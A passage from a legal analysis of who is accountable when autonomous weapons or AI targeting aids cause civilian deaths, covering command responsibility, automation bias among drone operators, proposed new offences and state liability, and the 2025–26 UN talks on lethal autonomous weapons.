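Pyle thinks the commission applied strict liability (liability without fault) and that the US Supreme Court replaced it with a "should have known" test. This probably reads too much into the Court's decision. The Court recognised a commander's duty to take whatever measures were within his power and appropriate in the circumstances, but it was deciding whether the commission had authority to try Yamashita and did not weigh the evidence of what he knew. In 1948, American judges at Nuremberg set a more demanding test, which required a personal failing, such as supervision so poor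 that it amounted to criminal negligence.

The *Bemba* appeal is a better guide to what a commander has to do. In 2002, Jean-Pierre Bemba sent his militia from Congo into the Central African Republic, where its soldiers murdered, raped and looted. He set up inquiries and had some soldiers court-martialled, but the ICC's trial judges found these measures inadequate and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The appeal judgment, ICC (2018), lists what they thought he could have done instead, including training and supervising the troops properly, giving clearer orders, keeping soldiers away from civilians, and removing officers who had committed or condoned crimes.

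The appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) describes seven errors that the majority found in the trial judges' reasoning. The trial judges had overlooked how hard it was to investigate crimes in a foreign country from a distance, and had blamed Bemba for the poor results of inquiries conducted by others. They had also faulted him for not redeploying his troops, although the charges had never identified this as something he should have done.

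The two dissenting judges thought his measures had clearly fallen short. They noted that he could not point to any investigation he had attempted and found impossible. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* similarly complains that the majority set the bar for commanders "quite low".

A commander who learns that operators are not checking targets must make a reasonable effort to fix the problem, but need not succeed. If the commander orders an audit of the approvals and it is done badly, the commander is not automatically at fault. Buchan and Tsagourias add that this depends on whether the commander knew of serious shortcomings and could have corrected them. A prosecutor would be wise to state in the charges exactly which measures the commander should have taken, such as a longer review time or a second operator.

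### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

The main obstacle is that command responsibility makes a commander answer for someone else's crime, and no one may have committed a crime in the drone strike on the civilian car. The drone cannot commit one because it is not a person, and an operator who honestly believed the label probably committed no war crime.

Spadaro argues that effective control is a relationship between people. Commanders train soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and basic morality, and commanders can threaten them with punishment. A commander cannot do either with a drone, or hand it over to a prosecutor. Commanders can withdraw a drone or restrict where it flies, but they can do the same with any other weapon.

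Spadaro also holds that the subordinate must have satisfied every element of the crime, including the mental element. If the operator lacked the required state of mind, the superior is not responsible either.

Buchan and Tsagourias disagree on both points. They write about cyber weapons that choose which computer networks to attack, but their reasoning could apply to a drone. They argue that such a weapon resembles a soldier because a commander can give it orders, monitor it and correct it within an organised system of command. They also think the weapon need only commit a prohibited act, so if it directly attacks civilians, a commander who culpably failed to prevent this can be liable even though the weapon has no guilty mind.

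Their most persuasive example is a mentally ill soldier who kills civilians. The soldier's illness may be a defence, but they argue that it does not excuse a commander who let the killing happen. They also point out that commanders must intervene before a crime is complete, when nobody can be sure that all its elements will be present. They see the doctrine as punishing commanders for neglecting their own duty, not for sharing in a subordinate's crime.

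Spadaro replies that a defence such as mental illness is exceptional, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind. The crime of attacking civilians creates a further problem for Buchan and Tsagourias. A lawful attack on a military target may also kill civilians, and the attacker's intention often distinguishes such an attack from the crime. Without that mental element, it can be hard to tell which act was prohibited.

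Spadaro's position has much more support. Spadaro cites several other scholars who reject the comparison between weapons and subordinates, and Article 28 refers to "crimes". The ICC's trial judges described commanders as responsible for their subordinates' crimes, which undercuts the idea that the doctrine punishes only neglect of duty. Justice in Conflict also considers the doctrine's conditions strained when the weapon is autonomous. Some scholars who would extend the doctrine to machines propose new versions of it, which suggests they doubt the present law goes that far. Buchan and Tsagourias's argument is serious, and a prosecutor could try it but would probably lose.

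Even so, Spadaro's reading has the awkward consequence that a commander could avoid liability under Article 28 by hiding a malfunction report from the operators. Spadaro says that a first malfunction puts both the commander and the operator on notice. From then on, the commander must prevent any war crime an operator might commit with the faulty weapon. But the operator commits a crime only with a guilty mind, and an operator who never saw the report would not have one.

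### The commander's own decisions

Hiding the report could still make the commander directly liable. The Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even if that person is not criminally responsible. A commander who knew that the software had labelled a civilian car as a truck, kept this from the operator and ordered the attack could fall under this rule.

Most cases would be less clear. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) says that commanders are directly liable only if they wilfully contributed to a crime, and that nobody is directly liable if nobody intended the violation or acted recklessly. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) warns that the mental element may be impossible to prove once machines are too fast for people to supervise.

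However, commanders know some things that operators do not, because they see the totals. If tests show that 2% of the software's labels are wrong and a unit approves 200 labels without real checks, the commander can be about 98% certain that the unit will attack at least one wrong target.

That is close to the near certainty that the ICC requires. But a defence lawyer could reply that any general who orders a long campaign knows that some attacks will hit the wrong people, and that this does not make every general a war criminal. No court has decided whether near certainty about a large number of attacks counts as knowledge about one of them. Recklessness, which is enough under Additional Protocol I, would be easier to prove.

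Using a weapon with known errors is not necessarily reckless, since every weapon sometimes fails. Whether it is justified depends on the error rate, what other weapons are available and how well people check the results, which depends heavily on review times and staffing. If a ministry approved the drone on the assumption that operators would study each video for a minute, a commander who allows them five seconds, or gives each of them twelve drones to watch, has removed the check that made the error rate acceptable.

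The commander may not control some of these decisions. If headquarters sets the number of operators, the commander can still ask for more, or approve fewer attacks until they arrive. Commanders more often control training. Spadaro says operators need to learn how the system works, how it can malfunction and how to switch it off. The commander has to understand the system well enough to judge whether the operators are using it lawfully.

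Bad decisions about staffing or training are not war crimes in themselves, even if they breach the duty to take feasible precautions. In an international court, they would mainly be evidence of what the commander knew and was willing to risk. A court-martial could treat them as dereliction of duty.

### What a commander must know about automation bias

A commander today should know that people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right. Researchers have written about this problem for decades, and armed forces have lost aircraft because of it. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a lack of technical expertise is no excuse and that commanders must scrutinise a weapon's output before relying on it.

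General knowledge of this kind probably creates fairly modest duties. The commander should make sure operators learn which mistakes the software typically makes and find out how many of those mistakes they catch, for example by inserting known errors into training exercises. A commander who does neither may be negligent even without a specific warning.

Ignoring the problem becomes much harder to defend once the commander's own unit shows signs of it, such as operators who never reject a target, approvals that arrive faster than the video can load, or an earlier strike that killed civilians. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that commanders cannot be expected to know what is buried in reports too large or complex to manage. But they also say that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon without being able to reliably predict its behaviour.

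Liability under Article 28 depends on whether the commander should have known about *crimes*. A commander who knows that operators trust the software too much knows that they will make honest mistakes, which usually are not crimes. The evidence that best proves the commander's negligence may therefore also show that the operators were innocent, and without a guilty operator the charge against the commander fails. Evidence of automation bias is more useful to a prosecutor for charges based on the commander's own recklessness or neglect.

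### Human control and command accountability

Diplomats have long debated whether to require "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, and the United States objects that the phrase is ambiguous. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes to base the definition on command responsibility, so that the phrase means the control a commander needs to command responsibly. Commanders would have to be able to understand the weapon and explain its limits to their troops, restrict at least when and where it operates, and investigate if it does something unexpected.

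Miller gives the example of a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. A commander could restrict it to a stretch of road far from any town, at hours with little traffic, and use roadblocks to keep civilians out. Nearer a town, the commander might also need to prevent it from firing at hospitals or crowded districts. If these restrictions were not enough, a person would have to supervise each attack. Because an enemy might jam the radio link, the commander would also need to be able to set the weapon to stop attacking if it lost contact.

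Miller accepts that nobody may be liable for the first accident if it was unforeseeable, such as when an unexpected fault sends a satellite-guided bomb astray. The commander must then have the accident investigated and try to prevent another. Miller quotes Michael Meier, a senior Army legal adviser, who says that if accidents continue and nobody acts, a commander will struggle to argue that they are unforeseeable.

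This is a sensible way to decide what controls a weapon needs, but it relies on human supervision in the most dangerous places. The flight-simulator experiments suggest that supervisors will miss many of the errors they are meant to catch. A commander applying Miller's test should therefore know the error rates of both the weapon and the people checking it. Miller also says that a commander who fails to control the weapon may be criminally liable, but does not explain which subordinate would have committed the underlying crime. Spadaro's objection applies here too.

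Pyle, the Navy lawyer, thinks existing military accountability is sufficient. The paper begins with an imagined captain on trial in 2026 after a machine misidentifies another ship and causes a fatal collision. Pyle argues that the Navy can deal with such cases through criminal law, administrative penalties and policy. After the Fitzgerald's collision, for example, it also removed commanders at three levels above the ship. Removal requires only that superiors have lost confidence in an officer, so nobody has to prove that a subordinate committed a crime. Pyle accepts that a commander may be less responsible if superiors insisted on using the machine against the commander's advice.

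Pyle is right that armed forces already have the power to act against a negligent commander. They are less certain to use it, because the decision belongs to other officers, who may have approved the same weapon or set the same staffing levels. Administrative penalties can also be secret, as they were after the Gettysburg's shootdown, so the relatives of someone killed by a drone might never learn whether anyone lost a command.

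### A commander who received two reports

Suppose a colonel commands six operators who review targets for armed drones. A shift supervisor reports that some of them are approving targets without opening the video. The colonel files the report and does nothing. Two weeks later, a technician reports that the operators approved 200 targets in the past week but opened the video for only 20. Tests have shown that 2% of the software's labels are wrong. The colonel again does nothing. Three days later, without opening the video, an operator approves an attack on the car with suitcases on its roof, and the family inside dies.

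An ICC prosecutor could easily prove that the colonel had effective control and took no reasonable measures. The colonel could have ordered the operators to watch the videos, paused the attacks or asked for more staff. *Bemba* gives some protection to commanders whose measures fail, but the colonel took none. The suitcases were clearly visible, so watching the video would probably have prevented the attack. That should satisfy most views of causation, although ICC judges have disagreed about how strong the causal link must be and whether the prosecutor has to prove one.

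The charge would still fail on Spadaro's reading, because the operator suspected nothing and therefore committed no crime. Buchan and Tsagourias's reading would help the prosecutor only if judges extended it from machines to operators who make honest mistakes. Even then, the defence could argue that the reports were about unopened videos, not attacks on civilians. A report that an earlier unchecked approval had killed a family would be much stronger evidence.

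The result could change if the operator had suspected that the label was wrong. Under Additional Protocol I, the operator's recklessness could make the attack a serious breach, and the two reports might then be enough to make the colonel responsible for failing to prevent it. The colonel's liability would depend heavily on the operator's suspicion, which the colonel knew nothing about.

A charge based on the colonel's own conduct avoids this problem. After the first report, the colonel knew that some operators were not checking targets, but not how many, and a reasonable commander would have found out. Ignoring that report was probably negligent. After the second, the colonel knew that 180 targets had gone unchecked in a week and could work out that three or four of them were probably wrong. Letting the unit continue is strong evidence of recklessness, unless the colonel had a good reason,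 such as an enemy attack that left no time for the videos. The ICC would probably still acquit, but a national court applying the Protocol's standard could convict. A military prosecutor would have a simpler case for dereliction of duty.

Buchan and Tsagourias note that international courts have refused to hold commanders liable for crimes committed before they took over. But if the colonel had handed over command the day after the second report, the reports would still have been in the unit's files, and a new commander who read them and changed nothing would have been in much the same position as the colonel.

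The case would be different again if the colonel had answered the second report by telling the operators to keep up their speed. That would amount to an instruction not to check, similar to the policy in Gaza that some Israeli officers described. A prosecutor could then rely on that order as well as on the colonel's failure to supervise.

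## Proposals and rules for closing the gap

The colonel who ignored two reports could escape conviction at the ICC because the operator had committed no crime. Legal scholars have proposed new offences that would cover one or both of them, and a scheme under which the state would pay victims without proof of fault. Governments have also written rules on how people should supervise these weapons, though most are not binding.

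### New crimes

The legal scholar Jens Ohlin has proposed an offence of "recklessly perpetrating an international crime". Coco presents it as a way to hold people liable if they foresaw that a machine might be wrong and had reason to be more cautious. The ICC would probably acquit an operator who suspected an error and approved the strike anyway, but this offence would cover them. A separate offence would also let a court distinguish this operator from someone who set out to kill civilians.

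Ohlin's offence would cover the colonel more easily than most operators, because the colonel had read both reports. An operator who trusts the drone completely does not foresee the risk.

The drawback is that liability would depend on what people knew, so commanders could protect themselves by never measuring the drone's error rate. To prevent this, armed forces would have to make the measurement compulsory.

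Coco suggests that lawmakers consider going further by requiring only negligence, or no guilty state of mind at all, for a conviction, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. A negligence offence would cover an operator who had five minutes to look at the video and never did. Coco hopes it would encourage operators to take more care, although the experiments have had mixed results on whether accountability reduces automation bias.

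Such an offence might matter even more for commanders, because command responsibility requires that a subordinate commit a crime. If a careless attack on civilians were a crime at the ICC, the colonel could be liable for failing to prevent the operator from committing it.

Prosecutors might charge only the operator, whose name is in the drone's log. Proving what a colonel or a ministry should have known takes longer and requires documents that the government controls. Requiring proof that the operator had the time, information and authority to check would be a better safeguard than lowering sentences, which would make the result less harsh but no fairer. An operator with two seconds and no video would then have a defence, and investigators would have a reason to ask who had arranged the job that way.

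National parliaments are more likely than the ICC to adopt a negligence offence. An amendment to the ICC's list of crimes applies only to member states that accept it, and the United States, Russia and Israel are not members.

Strict criminal liability is much harder to defend. An operator who carefully studied a blurred video and made a reasonable mistake would be guilty, and the conviction would not show other operators what to do differently. Liability would also tend to fall on the most junior person, because it is easier to prove who pressed a button than who made a bad staffing decision. Coco acknowledges that strict liability may conflict with the principle that people should be punished only for their own fault, but does not try to resolve this.

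Many countries have strict liability for minor offences such as selling unsafe food. But fining a business that profits from the food is very different from convicting a soldier over a death in war. Liability without fault makes more sense for an organisation that can pay and change how it uses the weapon.

### Making states pay

Under existing law, a state is responsible for conduct in war that breaches an international obligation and that the law attributes to the state. Additional Protocol I attributes to a state everything that members of its armed forces do, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by showing that an operator ignored the manual.

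A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty, because its responsibility depends on whether it did what the rule required. Suppose the video of the civilian car was clear and there was time to watch it, but nobody did. The state then failed to take feasible precautions, whether the cause was a lazy operator, a negligent colonel or a shortage of staff. It must make reparation, usually compensation.

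In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm done during Uganda's military intervention there, including $225 million for harm to people. The award did not require any Ugandan soldier to be convicted first. But Congo had brought the case in 1999, and the award went to its government rather than directly to the victims.

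State responsibility for a computerised weapon can still be difficult to establish. Bo and colleagues point out that so many people help to develop and use these weapons that it may be hard to tell when and where someone broke a rule, or how one person's lapse relates to another's. States also disagree about what the rules require of each person.

Even when the breach is clear, victims seldom recover anything. They usually cannot bring an international claim themselves, so they depend on their own government, which may have other priorities. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Victims generally cannot sue in their local courts either, because states are immune from being sued in each other's courts over what their armed forces do in war. In 2012 the International Court held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing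 victims of Nazi crimes to sue it in Italian courts.

The courts of the attacking state are often no more helpful. In 2009 an air strike ordered by a German colonel on two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed many civilians. Germany's highest civil court rejected relatives' claims in 2016, holding that German law on official liability did not cover military operations abroad. American law has similar barriers. A government may offer condolence payments instead, but it decides the amount and usually admits no liability.

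Crootof's proposal for "war torts" would remove the need to prove fault. In the 2016 version, a state would be liable for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons even if nobody had acted wilfully or recklessly. Crootof's later article extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks. This would help people who may get nothing under existing law, such as the family of someone killed because an operator made a reasonable mistake about a blurred video.

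War torts would also make secrecy less of an obstacle. A family would have to prove that the state's weapon caused the death, but would not need classified logs to show that the operator was careless. The government that chose to give one operator twelve drones would pay the compensation.

States have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million to settle the claim. Falling satellites are rare, but a state at war might face thousands of claims, and the states that use these weapons most would have the most to lose by agreeing to such liability.

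A wealthy state might also treat compensation as a running cost and change nothing. Families would not learn from a payment who had made the decisions that led to a death. Many relatives of the people killed on flight 752 wanted to know this.

Another weakness of a scheme limited to autonomous weapons is that a state could avoid it by requiring an operator to click once before each drone attack. The scheme would also not cover Lavender and Maven, because they are decision-support systems. Crootof's later version avoids this problem because it applies to civilian harm in armed conflict generally.

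### What current rules require

A UN group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The most direct wording on human supervision is in the group's drafts, in an American directive and in an international declaration.

| Text | Wording | Whom it binds |
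|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The US Department of Defense |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | States should train people "to mitigate the risk of automation bias" | Nobody |
| UN draft, May 2025 | States should "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" | Nobody |
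| UN draft, December 2025 | States should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" | Nobody |

None of these texts makes a particular person or state liable for an error that a supervisor missed.

The American directive comes closest to having legal force. A service member who violates it could face a charge of dereliction of duty, but its term "appropriate" is so vague that a prosecutor would much prefer to rely on a unit procedure requiring operators to watch the video. The directive gives victims no right to compensation. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026 that could change the wording.

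The Political Declaration, which the United States launched, is broader in one respect. As quoted by Kahn and colleagues, it calls for training people who "use or approve the use of" military AI. That includes decision-support systems such as Maven and the commanders who act on their recommendations. But it asks only for training, which does little for an operator who has 20 seconds for each target.

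The UN drafts are narrower. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Lavender would not meet this definition, so the draft's passage on automation bias would not apply to officers reviewing its lists. A drone that can attack with or without an operator's approval probably would meet it, even when set to wait for approval. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair of the talks said that what matters is what a system can do.

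Of the verbs that changed between the two UN drafts, "detect" was the most useful. An armed force cannot detect automation bias without measuring how often its operators accept wrong answers, and those figures would be important evidence after a bad strike. "Prevent" is weaker than it sounds, because a state could claim to be preventing the bias by adding an hour to a training course.

Under the December draft, states should take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, recommended deleting that phrase in its statement *Box IV* (2026) because it wanted the text to become legally binding.

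The December draft's provisions on accountability mostly repeat existing law. They affirm that states and individuals remain responsible because responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, and they require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations. Because these mechanisms need only be internal, an armed force could investigate itself and never publish the result. In the case of the Minab strike, the result of such an investigation has so far not been published.

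### The talks in Geneva

The UN group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation that human control and judgment are needed to comply with international law. But it said Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, which lost its references to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch did not list the passage on automation bias among the deletions.

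Losing "traceability", the ability to work out afterwards who and what led to a strike, matters most for legal responsibility. A state that had accepted the term would have found it harder to justify a weapon that kept no useful records.

The negotiators were wary of treaty-like language. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final week, the chair explained that one paragraph had been dropped because some delegations would not accept "shall", and replacing it with "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the adopted text as non-binding and reports that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment. Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control.

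The treaty's members then met from 16 November for their Review Conference, held every five years. Before the conference, at least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the expert group will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the new mandate a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

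Support for a treaty is broad. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate these weapons. But decisions under the weapons convention require consensus, so a single state can block them. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's statement that moving the discussion to another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined it.

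Even a binding agreement based on the current text might leave the operator's job poorly defined. The legal scholar Elliot Winter notes in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* that the chair's April 2026 proposals required a way to deactivate the weapon but did not settle how far an operator must be able to intervene during an attack. The options in the literature range from the ability to cancel an attack to direct control at all times.

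Winter prefers that operators supervise the weapon throughout its operation and be able to intervene. This would give them a clear duty, but people supervise badly over long periods. Unless the treaty also limited shift lengths and the number of weapons each person watches, it could make more operators legally responsible for errors they are unlikely to notice.

### Evidence that would make negligence provable

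Armed forces can keep better evidence without a treaty. To prove negligence, investigators need to know what an operator could see, how much time the operator had and how the operator used it. Several practical duties could supply this evidence, though a unit under pressure could treat any of them as a formality.

Coco suggests requiring operators to explain fully, in writing, why they approved a machine's decision or chose not to veto it, an idea borrowed from proposals on AI in criminal justice. An explanation written at the time would be better evidence of what the operator believed than later testimony. If an operator wrote "no sign of civilians" without opening the video, the false statement would be strong evidence against them.

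Operators who had to give written reasons for dozens of approvals a day would soon paste in the same sentence or choose "consistent with military activity" from a menu. A stricter rule could require them to name one fact that did not come from the machine, preferably before seeing its label. Written reasons would also be of little use for an operator on the loop who never noticed the car, because that operator made no decision to explain.

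One proposal is to log what the operator viewed and for how long. A log could help a court tell negligence from recklessness by showing whether the operator opened the video and what they looked at. It could also clear an operator whose video failed to load, but only if it recorded what was on the operator's screen as well as the data the computer had. Bo and colleagues think digital logs might help investigators trace violations to particular people, but they caution that the practical effects are not well understood.

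A log cannot prove that anyone was paying attention, since an operator can leave a video playing while looking at a phone. A camera facing the operator helps only if someone watches the footage, which Uber's supervisors rarely did. The log may also be useless to victims if the unit under investigation can delete it or the government classifies it. An inspector outside the chain of command should therefore hold a copy.

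A rule could set a minimum review time for each target. If the minimum is five minutes, an approval after 20 seconds is a clear breach. The rule would also make unreasonable orders easier to identify. One operator could review at most 96 targets in an eight-hour shift, so a commander who demands 200 has effectively ordered the operator to break the rule.

But operators can wait out the five minutes without checking anything. The rule is also pointless if the only information available is whether the target is a man. And it could not apply to a crew that has one minute to decide whether a missile is about to hit them. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, and commanders would be tempted to use it whenever they were busy.

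For weapons that act too fast for any review, more of the evidence has to come from before the attack. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. Commanders would study the weapon in simulations, slowed down where necessary, and then authorise in writing what it may do. The document would show who had accepted which risks and what they knew, but it could easily become a standard form that a busy commander signs without reading.

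Software could occasionally show operators a false target that the weapon cannot attack, and record whether they reject it. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The results would show whether an operator generally checked targets and whether commanders knew when operators were failing to do so.

One missed test proves little, because an operator careful enough to catch 80% of these errors will still miss one in five. That operator would have only about a one in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of missing five out of five, assuming the tests are equally hard and one miss does not make another more likely. An operator who missed all five was almost certainly checking less carefully than that, though this would not prove that they failed to check the civilian car.

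Planted errors don't show whether operators are monitoring the weapon properly if the errors are too easy or operators learn to recognise them. A unit could report that its operators caught 95% of planted errors showing school buses, even though they missed nearly every case in which the software mistook a loaded family car for a target. Planted errors should therefore resemble the software's real mistakes, and someone outside the unit should design them.

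*The authority to refuse.* A court can more fairly blame an operator for approving a doubtful target if the operator was free to reject it. Soldiers must already refuse obviously unlawful orders, but an order to strike a possible military truck seen in a poor image is not obviously unlawful. A specific right to refuse when in doubt would cover such cases. If a superior overruled the refusal, the record would show that the superior was told of the doubt, which could be strong evidence of the superior's recklessness.

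The right to refuse a target would mean little if operators who used it lost promotions or had to justify every refusal to a commander demanding more targets. Investigators should therefore find out what happened to those who refused. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a three-page report, operators can reasonably conclude that their commanders want them to approve.
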